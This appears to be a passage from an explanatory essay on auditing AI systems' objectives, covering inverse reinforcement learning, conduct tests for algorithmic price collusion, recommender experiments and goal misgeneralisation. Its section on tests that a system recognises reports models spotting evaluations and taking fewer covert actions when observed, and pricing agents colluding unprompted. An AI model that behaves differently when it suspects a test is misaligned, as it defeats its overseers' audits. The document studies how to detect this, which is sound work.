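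Another approach is to observe choices made under the same objective in two environments. Any reward that fits the choices in both must differ from the true reward by a potential shaping term in each environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the choices identify the reward up to a constant if the discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a way that leaves a constant as the only term that meets both conditions.

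Suppose the platform adds a daily time limit, and bait then hooks users only half the time. Under Reward 1, the share of bait remains 73%. Under Reward 2, bait is now worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 more than a useful post, and the share falls to 63%. About a hundred posts would be enough to separate those rates by two standard errors. But if the limit only reduced bait's chance of hooking users from 100% to 99%, the shares would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the auditor would need about 250,000 posts. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated choices can become large errors in the inferred reward when the environments are nearly alike.

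Their theorem also assumes that the agent chooses as well as it can in both environments. A deployed model may not respond to the time limit and may keep showing bait 73% of the time whatever its reward, in which case the auditor would mistake Reward 2 for Reward 1. Retraining the model would let it adapt but could also change its objective, as in the example of the closing rivals. The best changes for an auditor are therefore ones that are detectable from a frozen model's inputs and that the model has learned to respond to.

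If auditors can choose the environments, they may need only a few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that always takes a best action and whose reward depends only on the state. No experiment can reveal the units of the reward or a constant added to the reward in every state, because neither affects behaviour in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. Other ambiguities, which they call experimental, arise when two rewards fit the behaviour in the observed environment but another environment could separate them.

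Their method first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one. Each choice shows which of the two it prefers, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst one. In every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds show where the state lies between the best and the worst. All the states can be tested at once, so 27 experiments would place 1,000 states to within 1% of the full range (10 to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the odds).

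Nobody can change a live platform that freely. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always heads for square x might also value square y, but a single maze may not show it. If the agent chooses y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the experimenter learns that y is valuable and roughly how the two compare. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even for the best single-maze method, the largest error in any square's value averaged more than 5. Their method picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, and it comes close to the best possible strategy if allowed somewhat more experiments.

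Auditors who must wait for changes get no such guarantee. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), an experimenter who chooses the tasks can find the reward quickly, but one who cannot choose them may see the same task forever. The second experimenter can still learn to predict behaviour in familiar tasks, but this is little help when a remedy creates an unfamiliar task.

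### Rotating demand

The classic example of a change that separates two objectives comes from pricing. High prices may mean that sellers are acting together to maximise their joint profit, or that they are competing but have high costs. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, asked whether market prices and quantities can reveal sellers' conduct, meaning how they set prices, when nobody outside the firms knows their costs.

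Suppose demand is P = 40 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold. Competing sellers who take the price as given produce until the price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If marginal cost is 10 + 2Q, they sell 10 units at a price of 30. A monopolist takes into account that selling more lowers the price of every unit, so its revenue from one more unit is only 40 − 2Q, and it produces until that revenue equals marginal cost. If its marginal cost is 10 + Q, it also sells 10 units at a price of 30.

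| Demand | Price-takers, marginal cost 10 + 2Q | Monopolist, marginal cost 10 + Q |
|---|---|---|
| P = 40 − Q | 10 units at 30 | 10 units at 30 |
| P = 46 − Q | 12 units at 34 | 12 units at 34 |
| P = 50 − 2Q | 10 units at 30 | 8 units at 34 |

The two explanations make the same predictions for every parallel shift in demand, such as the one in the second row. In the third row, demand has rotated around the original point, so buyers would still take 10 units at a price of 30 but are less sensitive to price changes. Price-takers have no reason to change anything, but the monopolist raises the price because it now loses fewer sales by doing so.

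The conduct parameter θ allows for cases in between. It is 0 for perfect competition and 1 for a monopoly or perfect cartel. If demand falls by b in price for each extra unit and marginal cost is 10 + cQ, sellers set

P = 10 + (c + θb)Q

Parallel shifts reveal only the sum c + θb, which is 2 for both kinds of seller in the table. When b rises from 1 to 2, the sum increases by θ, so it stays at 2 for the price-takers and rises to 3 for the monopolist.

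A change in slope alone isn't enough, however. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, correct an influential 1982 theorem by Lawrence Lau and show that both the slope and the intercept of demand must change, either together or separately. Suppose demand is P = 40 − bQ, and only b varies. Price-takers with marginal cost 10 + 2Q then produce the same price and quantity as a monopolist with marginal cost 4Q − 20. Both sell 10 units at 30 when b is 1, and 7.5 units at 25 when b is 2. This holds only up to b = 4, above which the monopolist's marginal cost would be negative.

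Bresnahan suggested that a change in the price of a substitute could rotate demand. A new price-comparison app might rotate demand for an online shop. The auditor has to assume that the app doesn't affect the shop's costs and that the pricing program has learned how demand changed. A program that hasn't learned this would leave its price at 30 and look competitive.

### Conduct tests in real markets

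Most markets have many different products, so economists now use a more general version of this test. As Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues explain in *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023), researchers first estimate demand, then calculate the markup that each theory of conduct implies and subtract it from the price to get an implied cost. Next, they look for an instrument, something that changes markups but is unrelated to unobserved costs. If a theory is true, its implied cost doesn't vary with the instrument.

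Suppose a rival shop closes and the remaining shop's price rises by $4. If competition implies that the markup should rise by $3.50, the implied cost has risen by $0.50. If joint pricing implies a markup rise of only $1, the implied cost has risen by $3. The closure shouldn't have affected costs, so with enough data, testing each theory separately will reject both. Duarte and colleagues prefer a test of which theory fits better. Here that is competition, and the test can still reach the correct conclusion if the model of demand is slightly wrong. But it can only compare theories the researcher has thought of.

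The test is also uninformative if the instrument barely affects markups. A chain that charges the same price in hundreds of towns will hardly react to a closure in one of them, whatever its objective. If a seller sets its markup at a fixed percentage of cost, no valid instrument can reveal the percentage. Duarte and colleagues tested five theories of how yogurt makers and retailers set prices, and found that some commonly used instruments had almost no power to distinguish them. The strong instruments all supported the theory that manufacturers set the retail price. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) uses this dependence on instruments to infer conduct, by comparing whether instruments based on a firm's own products work better or worse than instruments that also include the products of suspected partners.

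Firms' conduct can change quickly. An early test, *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987), found that American car prices were consistent with collusion in 1954 and 1956 but with competition in 1955.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applies a conduct test to rent-setting software, using rents and occupancy in American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. The software made rents fall further in downturns and rise further in recoveries. The test favoured the theory that landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit, rather than the theory that they compete. The paper estimates that the resulting increase in markups averaged $25 a month per unit across 4.2 million units, while slides by Calder-Wang and Kim give $53.

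According to the slides, the test did not favour coordination between landlords who used different software. This makes it harder to attribute the rents to something that affected all landlords, such as a housing shortage. But Calder-Wang and Kim say their result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Rents can match those that would maximise joint profit even if the software does not have that objective. The software also pools landlords' data, which might raise rents even if each landlord pursued only its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this explanation from collusion.

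### Auditing a pricing program for regret

A regulator may want to test a single seller's program without modelling the whole market. Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024. It uses regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging a different price while everyone else's prices stayed as they were. For each price p that the program charged, the auditor finds the single replacement p′ that would have earned the most on the same days. Over T days, the calibrated regret is

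R = (1/T) Σₚ max over p′ of Σ [profit on day t at p′ − profit on day t at p]

where the inner sum covers the days on which the program charged p. A program that pursues its own profit and learns well should have a regret close to zero. If it keeps prices at a jointly profitable level, it passes up gains from undercutting its rivals, so its regret stays high.

Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day at $30 and would have sold 16 at $26. If each unit costs the shop $10, it earns $200 a day but could have earned $256, a regret of $56. If each unit costs $20, it earns $100 and would have earned only $96 at the lower price, so it has no regret. This is Bresnahan's problem again, since a colluding seller with low costs looks like a competing seller with high ones. Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a seller could pass the test by overstating its costs, and suggested accepting only costs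 that are reasonable for the industry.

The auditor also needs to know how much the shop would have sold at $26. The 2024 version required programs to try every price occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses the highest regret consistent with the data. In either version, high regret shows that the program's prices didn't maximise its own immediate profit, but not why. The program might be colluding or just bad at setting prices. To find out how rivals respond to a price cut, the auditor needs to run a different experiment and force one.

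### Changing the recommender or the user

With recommenders, researchers can sometimes change the ranking while keeping the users the same. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed a group of users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The engagement-based ranking showed them more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said it made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may have favoured posts that agreed with users' views.

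Milli and colleagues therefore attribute the extra hostility to the ranking rather than to what users say they want. But the ranking responds to clicks, and a chronological feed removes that response along with everything else the ranking does. Comparing the two feeds can't show whether the system gives weight to hostility itself or only to clicks.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did the reverse in a 2024 study of YouTube, keeping the recommender and replacing the user with bots. The bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat the bots like that person. Some bots then continued with that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied people, and the difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan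 content. When bots switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting their partisan history after about 30 videos. The researchers concluded that partisan viewing mostly reflected users' preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderated it.

These results would be compatible even if they came from the same platform. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with people's own choices, including searches and links from elsewhere. A recommender could show more partisan content than a chronological feed but less than its most avid users seek out. The bot experiment also can't show whether earlier recommendations helped form the tastes that the bots copied.

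Newer experiments have measured how a changed feed affects people. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported on a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of consenting users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. Over ten days, this shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and more exposure to the posts made those feelings colder. Because the researchers controlled the reordering, they could attribute the shift to the posts' positions without knowing X's objective.

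Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. An auditor who turned off the algorithm and saw little change might therefore wrongly conclude that users' own tastes alone had been responsible.

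## Behaviour after shocks and in situations equilibrium never shows

When two objectives fit the same log, the log gives no warning of how they will differ once conditions change.

If the operator of the feed with calm and hooked users removes autoplay and bait no longer hooks anybody, useful posts and bait posts both leave the user calm. The share of bait then stays at 73% under Reward 1, as it does for the last post before a user closes their account. Under Reward 2, it falls to 52% once the system has adapted, because bait keeps only its direct reward of 0.1.

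Many other objectives also fit the old log. The table shows five of them, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Payoff per period with a hooked user | Payoff per bait post | Bait share before | Bait share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 73% | 87% |
| 0 (Reward 1) | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 (Reward 2) | 0.1 | 73% | 52% |
| 1.11 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 73% | 31% |

The payoff for a hooked user could be any number, so the old log is consistent with any new share between 0% and 100%. (These rewards differ by potential shaping, which preserves behaviour only while each post has the same effect on the user.)

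After the change, about two dozen posts would be enough to distinguish a 73% share from a 52% share. The auditor could also calculate the payoff for bait from the new share. If the share settles at 60%, the payoff is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the remaining 0.59 of bait's old advantage came from hooking users.

### One policy, two theories

Macroeconomists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether a central bank could steady the economy by adjusting the money supply. One theory held that any change in the money supply affects output, and the other that only unexpected changes do. Sargent (1975) proved in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* that the two theories fit the data equally well as long as the bank follows a single policy rule.

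A small example shows why. Let y be how far output is from its trend and m how far the money supply is from its own, with y₋₁ for output in the previous quarter. The bank expands the money supply when output is low, following the rule

m = −0.5y₋₁ + ε

where ε is a random surprise. The two theories are

any change matters: y = m + 0.9y₋₁ + u

only surprises matter: y = (m − expected m) + 0.4y₋₁ + u

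where u is a random disturbance to output. People know the rule, so they expect m to be −0.5y₋₁. Substituting that into the second equation turns it into the first, with the same disturbance in every quarter.

Now the bank strengthens its response from 0.5 to 0.9. If any change in money matters, the new rule is an improvement because it completely cancels the effect of last quarter's output. If only surprises matter, the new rule achieves nothing because people expect the stronger response. A slump of 10 still leaves output 4 below trend a quarter later, as it did before.

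Sargent, in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, concluded that only a change of policy regime could provide evidence about which equation would survive such a change. He and Salih Neftci found two American examples, one in 1965 and one after 1929, and tested whether each equation stayed the same across the break. For 1965, the equation in which any change matters failed, with a p-value of 0.002, while the equation in which only surprises matter passed at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of 0.062. For the earlier break, the p-values were 0.008 and 0.076 respectively. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems fair, because the second equation only narrowly avoided rejection and it was still possible that neither was stable.

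### Beliefs that nothing tests

The people in a market can also be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a state in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. Beliefs about off-path behaviour, meaning what others would do in situations that don't arise in equilibrium, may be false. These mistakes can last indefinitely because nobody acts in a way that would reveal them.

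Some false beliefs do get corrected. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, give the example of a ruler who takes one unit of a peasant's harvest of four in peacetime and all of it in wartime. War comes half the time, so planting leaves the peasant 1.5 units on average, more than the 1 unit from eating the seed. An adviser sees in the records that the low tax raises 1 and the high tax raises 4, and recommends the high tax every year. The peasant then stops planting and revenue falls to zero, so the ruler learns that the advice was wrong. The example illustrates the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

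In their other example, the mistake persists. Two countries compete for two units of foreign investment. Each unit is worth 3 to the country and the investor combined if the country grants the investor a monopoly, and 4 if it makes investors compete. The investor prefers monopolies, so when one country occasionally refuses to grant one, all the investment goes to the other. An international agency that sets policy for both countries therefore sees that refusing a monopoly leads to no investment. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both and the combined value would be higher, but the agency never tries this.

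A pricing program could make the second kind of mistake. If it underestimates what it would earn by undercutting a rival, it won't undercut, and so won't make the sales that would correct the estimate. Its prices would stay high even if no rival would retaliate.

### Forcing a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment designed to distinguish collusion from a failure to learn. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing anyone who undercuts. Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but in one of them prices were even higher when the programs had no memory and ignored the future. Such programs can't punish a rival for undercutting, so their high prices looked like a failure to learn.

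The experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + β max Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, β is the discount factor (0.95 in the main experiment), and the maximum is over the actions b available next.

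Two programs sold competing products and could each choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Training stopped when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 sessions, the programs' final profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

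Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most in that period. After that, both programs went back to what they had learned. The rival responded by cutting its price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

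When the forced price cut was small, both programs then priced below it, which would be odd if they were drifting back to their starting point. Programs that had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, learned to charge prices fairly close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

### High prices from failed learning

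In 2022, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning programs could charge high prices even when they had no memory or no concern for the future. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced this result to how the programs explored. Their tables started with inflated estimates for every price. Each time a program tried a price, its estimate for that price fell and it switched to another, until the estimates matched its experience. The switching could stop before the program learned that undercutting was profitable.

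With random exploration, programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above the cost of 1. Sufficiently patient programs with memory earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. These programs punished a forced price cut, but programs whose high prices came from inflated estimates did not. Forcing a price cut can therefore reveal some failures of learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms keep prices high without ever punishing each other.

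When retaliation does occur, it is less clear that it keeps prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market and then switched off their learning. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both programs went back to their old prices or price cycle. But forcing a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival, also made the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of past prices led back to the same outcome. Those programs would have returned to it after any disturbance, so their return after a forced cut isn't evidence of a completed punishment.

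Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each frozen rival. The one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment, but the best deviation increased profits by 17.5% on average. They argue that prices stay high because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium.

Some of this evidence is consistent with the original interpretation. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some standard punishment strategies also respond to price increases, though they found it puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error. In 2020 they found that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, and that the average loss from a program's choice of price was only 0.2%. That figure assumes perfect play afterward. If the loss were repeated every period,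 it would add up to about 4% at a discount factor of 0.95, still well below 17.5%. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found punishment in every run that reached equilibrium play, and the punishment was more consistent than in the 2020 experiment. However, the deviation it tested was again a price cut to the level that maximizes immediate profit.

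An auditor who forces a price cut should therefore also force a price rise, and should look for the most profitable deviation, which may last for many periods. If the rival responds to cuts and rises in the same way, or if some deviation earns a good profit, the auditor has only weak evidence that the system is punishing undercutting.

Later experiments replaced Q-learning with language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected prices. The paper's analysis of off-path behaviour suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. High prices are harder to attribute to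 a fixed objective in the underlying model, because the same model set different prices under different instructions.

### Moving the coin

Training can leave an AI system's objective ambiguous. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agents' behaviour fitted two objectives equally well: getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

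Moving the coin is a less decisive test than it sounds, because an agent running to the right will pick up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is weak evidence that the agent ever pursued the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them. In general, the auditor needs to know how a system with the rival objective would perform in the new situation, since that system may also succeed much of the time.

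Varying the coin's position during training reduces the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the new levels, without any reward information from them. Both results concern preventing the ambiguity, and they don't help an auditor infer a finished system's objective from its training record, in which the coin may never have moved.

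### When the shock changes the system

Systems that keep learning may change their objectives or strategies in response to a shock, so the timing of the auditor's measurements matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues tried a similar swap in 2020 but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. An auditor who measured only after the recovery would underestimate how much the original prices had depended on which programs were paired. Measuring only at the start might lead the auditor to recommend separating the programs, without realising that they would learn to keep prices high with their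 new rivals.

Freezing the programs avoids this problem. They could still respond to a new rival without further training because their inputs included the rival's last price.

### Rare events

The auditor may also have to wait a long time for a useful shock. In Fudenberg and Levine's investment example, the agency could discover its mistake only when both countries refused to grant a monopoly. If each refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse only 1% of the time.

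Even a serious problem can go unnoticed when there are few crises to observe. A system with a 10% chance of behaving badly in each crisis has a 35% chance of behaving well in ten crises in a row (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Data from thousands of shops or users during each crisis doesn't necessarily help, because whatever else changed at the time probably affected all of them. Similarly, Sargent and Neftci had many years of data but only two changes of regime.

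### Tests that the system recognises

An auditor can stage a shock instead of waiting for one, but the system may respond to being tested. Calvano and colleagues didn't have this problem because their programs saw only the last two prices, so a forced price cut looked exactly like a voluntary one. A language model that reads emails, sales records and instructions has many more clues. If it recognises a test, it can treat the test as a separate state, and its choices there may not reveal what it would do in a real market.

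In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more or less often than that, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and be wrong.

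AI systems can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. An audit could therefore greatly understate collusion. Suppose a pricing system colludes in half of real markets and half of the tests it mistakes for real markets, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the auditor will find collusion in only 10% of them.

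An unstaged shock, such as a rival's bankruptcy, is less likely to look like a test. The auditor can compare the system's response to such an event with its response to a staged version of it. If the responses differ, the auditor has reason to doubt the other staged results, although the two events may also differ in ways unrelated to testing.

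## Reporting a range of possible objectives

An auditor who has used all the available shocks and experiments may still be unable to identify a system's objective. The auditor can then report every objective that fits the evidence, along with the assumptions that exclude the others. Econometricians call this partial identification. Molinari traces it to 1921, when the statistician Corrado Gini bounded the slope of a line fitted to data with measurement errors. Manski began to develop it systematically in 1989, starting with missing outcomes.

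Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants, and 8 of the 80 default. Nobody knows how many of the other 20 would have defaulted. From the data alone, the default rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 would have defaulted, to 28%, if all 20 would have. An analyst who assumes that the rejected applicants were at least as risky as the accepted ones can raise the lower limit to 10%. Assuming they were exactly as risky gives a single answer, 10%, but that assumption is hard to believe because the lender was trying to reject the risky applicants. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

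### Narrowing the range for the feed

In the feed example, the bait share of 60% is the sum of the system's own weight on bait (m), the pull of competition (k) and users' taste for bait (u). The table adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Range for m | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The three terms add up to 0.6 | Any value | Something else may contribute |
| No term is negative | 0 to 0.6 | Users may dislike bait |
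| u is between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | People may misreport their tastes in a survey |
| k is between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | The figures come from a rival's closure in another country |
| k is at most 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Only the operator's word supports it |

Under the first four assumptions, m is at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The auditor can therefore report that the system's objective gives some weight to bait, which makes it misaligned if users or the public wouldn't want that. But this weight could account for between a sixth and two-thirds of the bait, and retraining the system to remove it would leave a bait share between 20% and 50%. The fifth assumption raises the lower limit of m to 0.2. A reader who distrusts the operator can ignore that assumption and use the row above.

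The finding that m is above zero depends on the upper limits on both k and u. If either limit were removed, m could be zero. The auditor should also publish the combinations of values that fit, not just three separate ranges, because m can be 0.4 only if k and u are both 0.1.

If a fourth cause, the three-second view counter, adds 0.1 to the bait share, m could be zero and the finding would no longer hold. Molinari describes a complementary approach, sensitivity analysis, which starts with a full set of assumptions and relaxes the doubtful ones. Here it would show that the finding holds as long as any unlisted causes add less than 0.1 to the bait share.

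A narrow range can also be a warning, since it may be narrow only because the assumptions are barely compatible. Suppose the developer claims that m is at most 0.1. Together with the first four assumptions, this leaves only m = 0.1, k = 0.3 and u = 0.2. If the developer had claimed that m was at most 0.05, no values would fit, and the auditor would know that at least one assumption was false but not which one.

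### Sampling error

Suppose the auditor doesn't know the bait share exactly, but has checked 400 randomly chosen posts and found that 240 are bait. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which widens the range for m from 0.1–0.4 to about 0.05–0.45. This wider range is a confidence set. With 40,000 posts it would shrink to about 0.095–0.405, but more posts could never make it narrower than 0.1–0.4, because the rest of the width comes from not knowing k and u. Reporting both ranges shows readers how much more data would help. If the limits on k and u also come from samples, the confidence set must be even wider.

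An interval built this way will contain the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4 in 95% of samples. An auditor who only wants the interval to contain the true m can use a slightly narrower one, about 0.06–0.44. The true m can't be at both ends of the range at once, so only an error in one direction could exclude m.

In the feed example, an error in the bait share moves each end of the range by the same amount. In more complicated models, a small error can move the ends much further. Kaido and colleagues give an example in which the top of the range is a sharp point where two curves meet. With curves of that shape, shifting both by 0.001 can move the top by 0.1, so an auditor could estimate every constraint well and still get the range badly wrong.

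*Picture the Epsilon* (2026), which develops privacy audits for systems that generate images of people, distinguishes three kinds of result. A diagnostic tests whether two sets of images look different under a particular model. A population bound limits how much privacy the system can offer, given the true distributions of its outputs. A finite-sample confidence bound also accounts for the auditor having only a sample. Putting sample estimates into the formula for a population bound doesn't produce a confidence bound. In tests with known answers, one method gave large values even when there was no difference.

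### Predicting the effect of a fine

The auditor can sometimes predict a remedy's effect exactly without knowing the objective. In the feed with calm and hooked users, the system receives Reward 1 only for bait posts and Reward 2 mostly for hooked users, yet both rewards lead to a bait share of 73%.

Suppose a regulator fines the operator for every bait post, which lowers the system's payoff by 0.5. Under Reward 1, bait's advantage over a useful post falls from 1 to 0.5. Under Reward 2, bait's direct payoff falls from 0.1 to −0.4, but hooking the user still adds 0.9, so the advantage is again 0.5. Once the system has adapted, the bait share is 62% under either reward.

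This works because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, and subtracting the same fine from both leaves that difference unchanged. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that choice data identify the response to any change that adds amounts fixed in advance to an agent's payoffs, multiplies every payoff by one number, or adds the same constant to all of them. For any other change in payoffs, whether the data identify the response depends on how actions affect the state. The data also identify the effect of banning one option if the other options work as before.

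Percentage changes are usually less predictable. Suppose that, instead of imposing a fine, an advertising rule halves whatever the system gains or loses directly from each bait post.

| Payoff per period with a hooked user | Payoff per bait post | Bait share after a fine of 0.5 | Bait share after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Reward 1) | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 (Reward 2) | 0.1 | 62% | 72% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 62% | 80% |

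In the last row, the system takes a loss on each bait post to hook users. Halving that loss leads the system to show more of these posts.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulated market where entry costs a firm 9. A researcher who wrongly sets the scrap value to zero infers an entry cost of −0.5, as if firms were paid to enter. One who wrongly sets the fixed cost to zero infers 113.5. When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters 73.0% of the time. A subsidy of 0.9 raises this to 80.3%, and both wrong models predict that correctly. If the same subsidy is defined as 10% of the entry cost, the first model predicts a fall to 72.5% and the second a rise to 99.8%, because each takes 10% of its own wrong estimate. With data on American farmland, two sets of assumptions gave the same long-run response to crop returns but opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting.

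To use such a forecast, a regulator has to convert the fine from dollars into the model's units. If the fine equaled 1 in those units instead of 0.5, the bait share would fall to 50%. The auditor might be able to work out the conversion from how the system responded to an earlier change in a known payment, such as an advertising rate. The system also has to take the fine into account, so the operator may need to retrain it with the fine added to its reward and nothing else changed.

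The discount factor doesn't affect the forecast here, because the fine and the original bait share are the same for calm and hooked users. But if the fine applied only to bait shown to hooked users, the bait share for calm users would fall to 67% with a discount factor of 0.9 and stay at 73% with a discount factor of zero.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that their results cover one firm's best response while its rivals' behaviour stays fixed. A fine on every platform would also change what the rivals do, and there might be several equilibria. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) offers a method for predicting behaviour in a changed game from what the researcher has already established about the model's parameters.

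### Bounding the effect of other remedies

When the data don't identify a remedy's effect, the auditor can look for the largest and smallest effects consistent with them. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do this by searching over all payoffs that fit the observed choices and satisfy a few mild restrictions, such as requiring that costs not be negative.

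For the feed, suppose the auditor takes the discount factor to be 0.9 and otherwise assumes only that the system loses nothing directly from bait posts or hooked users. If the payoff for bait were halved, the bait share would be between 62% and 73%. If a redesign stopped bait from hooking anybody, the share would be between 50% and 73%. The auditor can't tell how much either remedy would help, only that neither would increase bait.

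The researchers also revisited a 2007 study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. They could confirm this ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if they assumed that the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting might work better than the alternatives, so policymakers who disagree about the ranking can check whether the amount varies.

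### Deciding from a range

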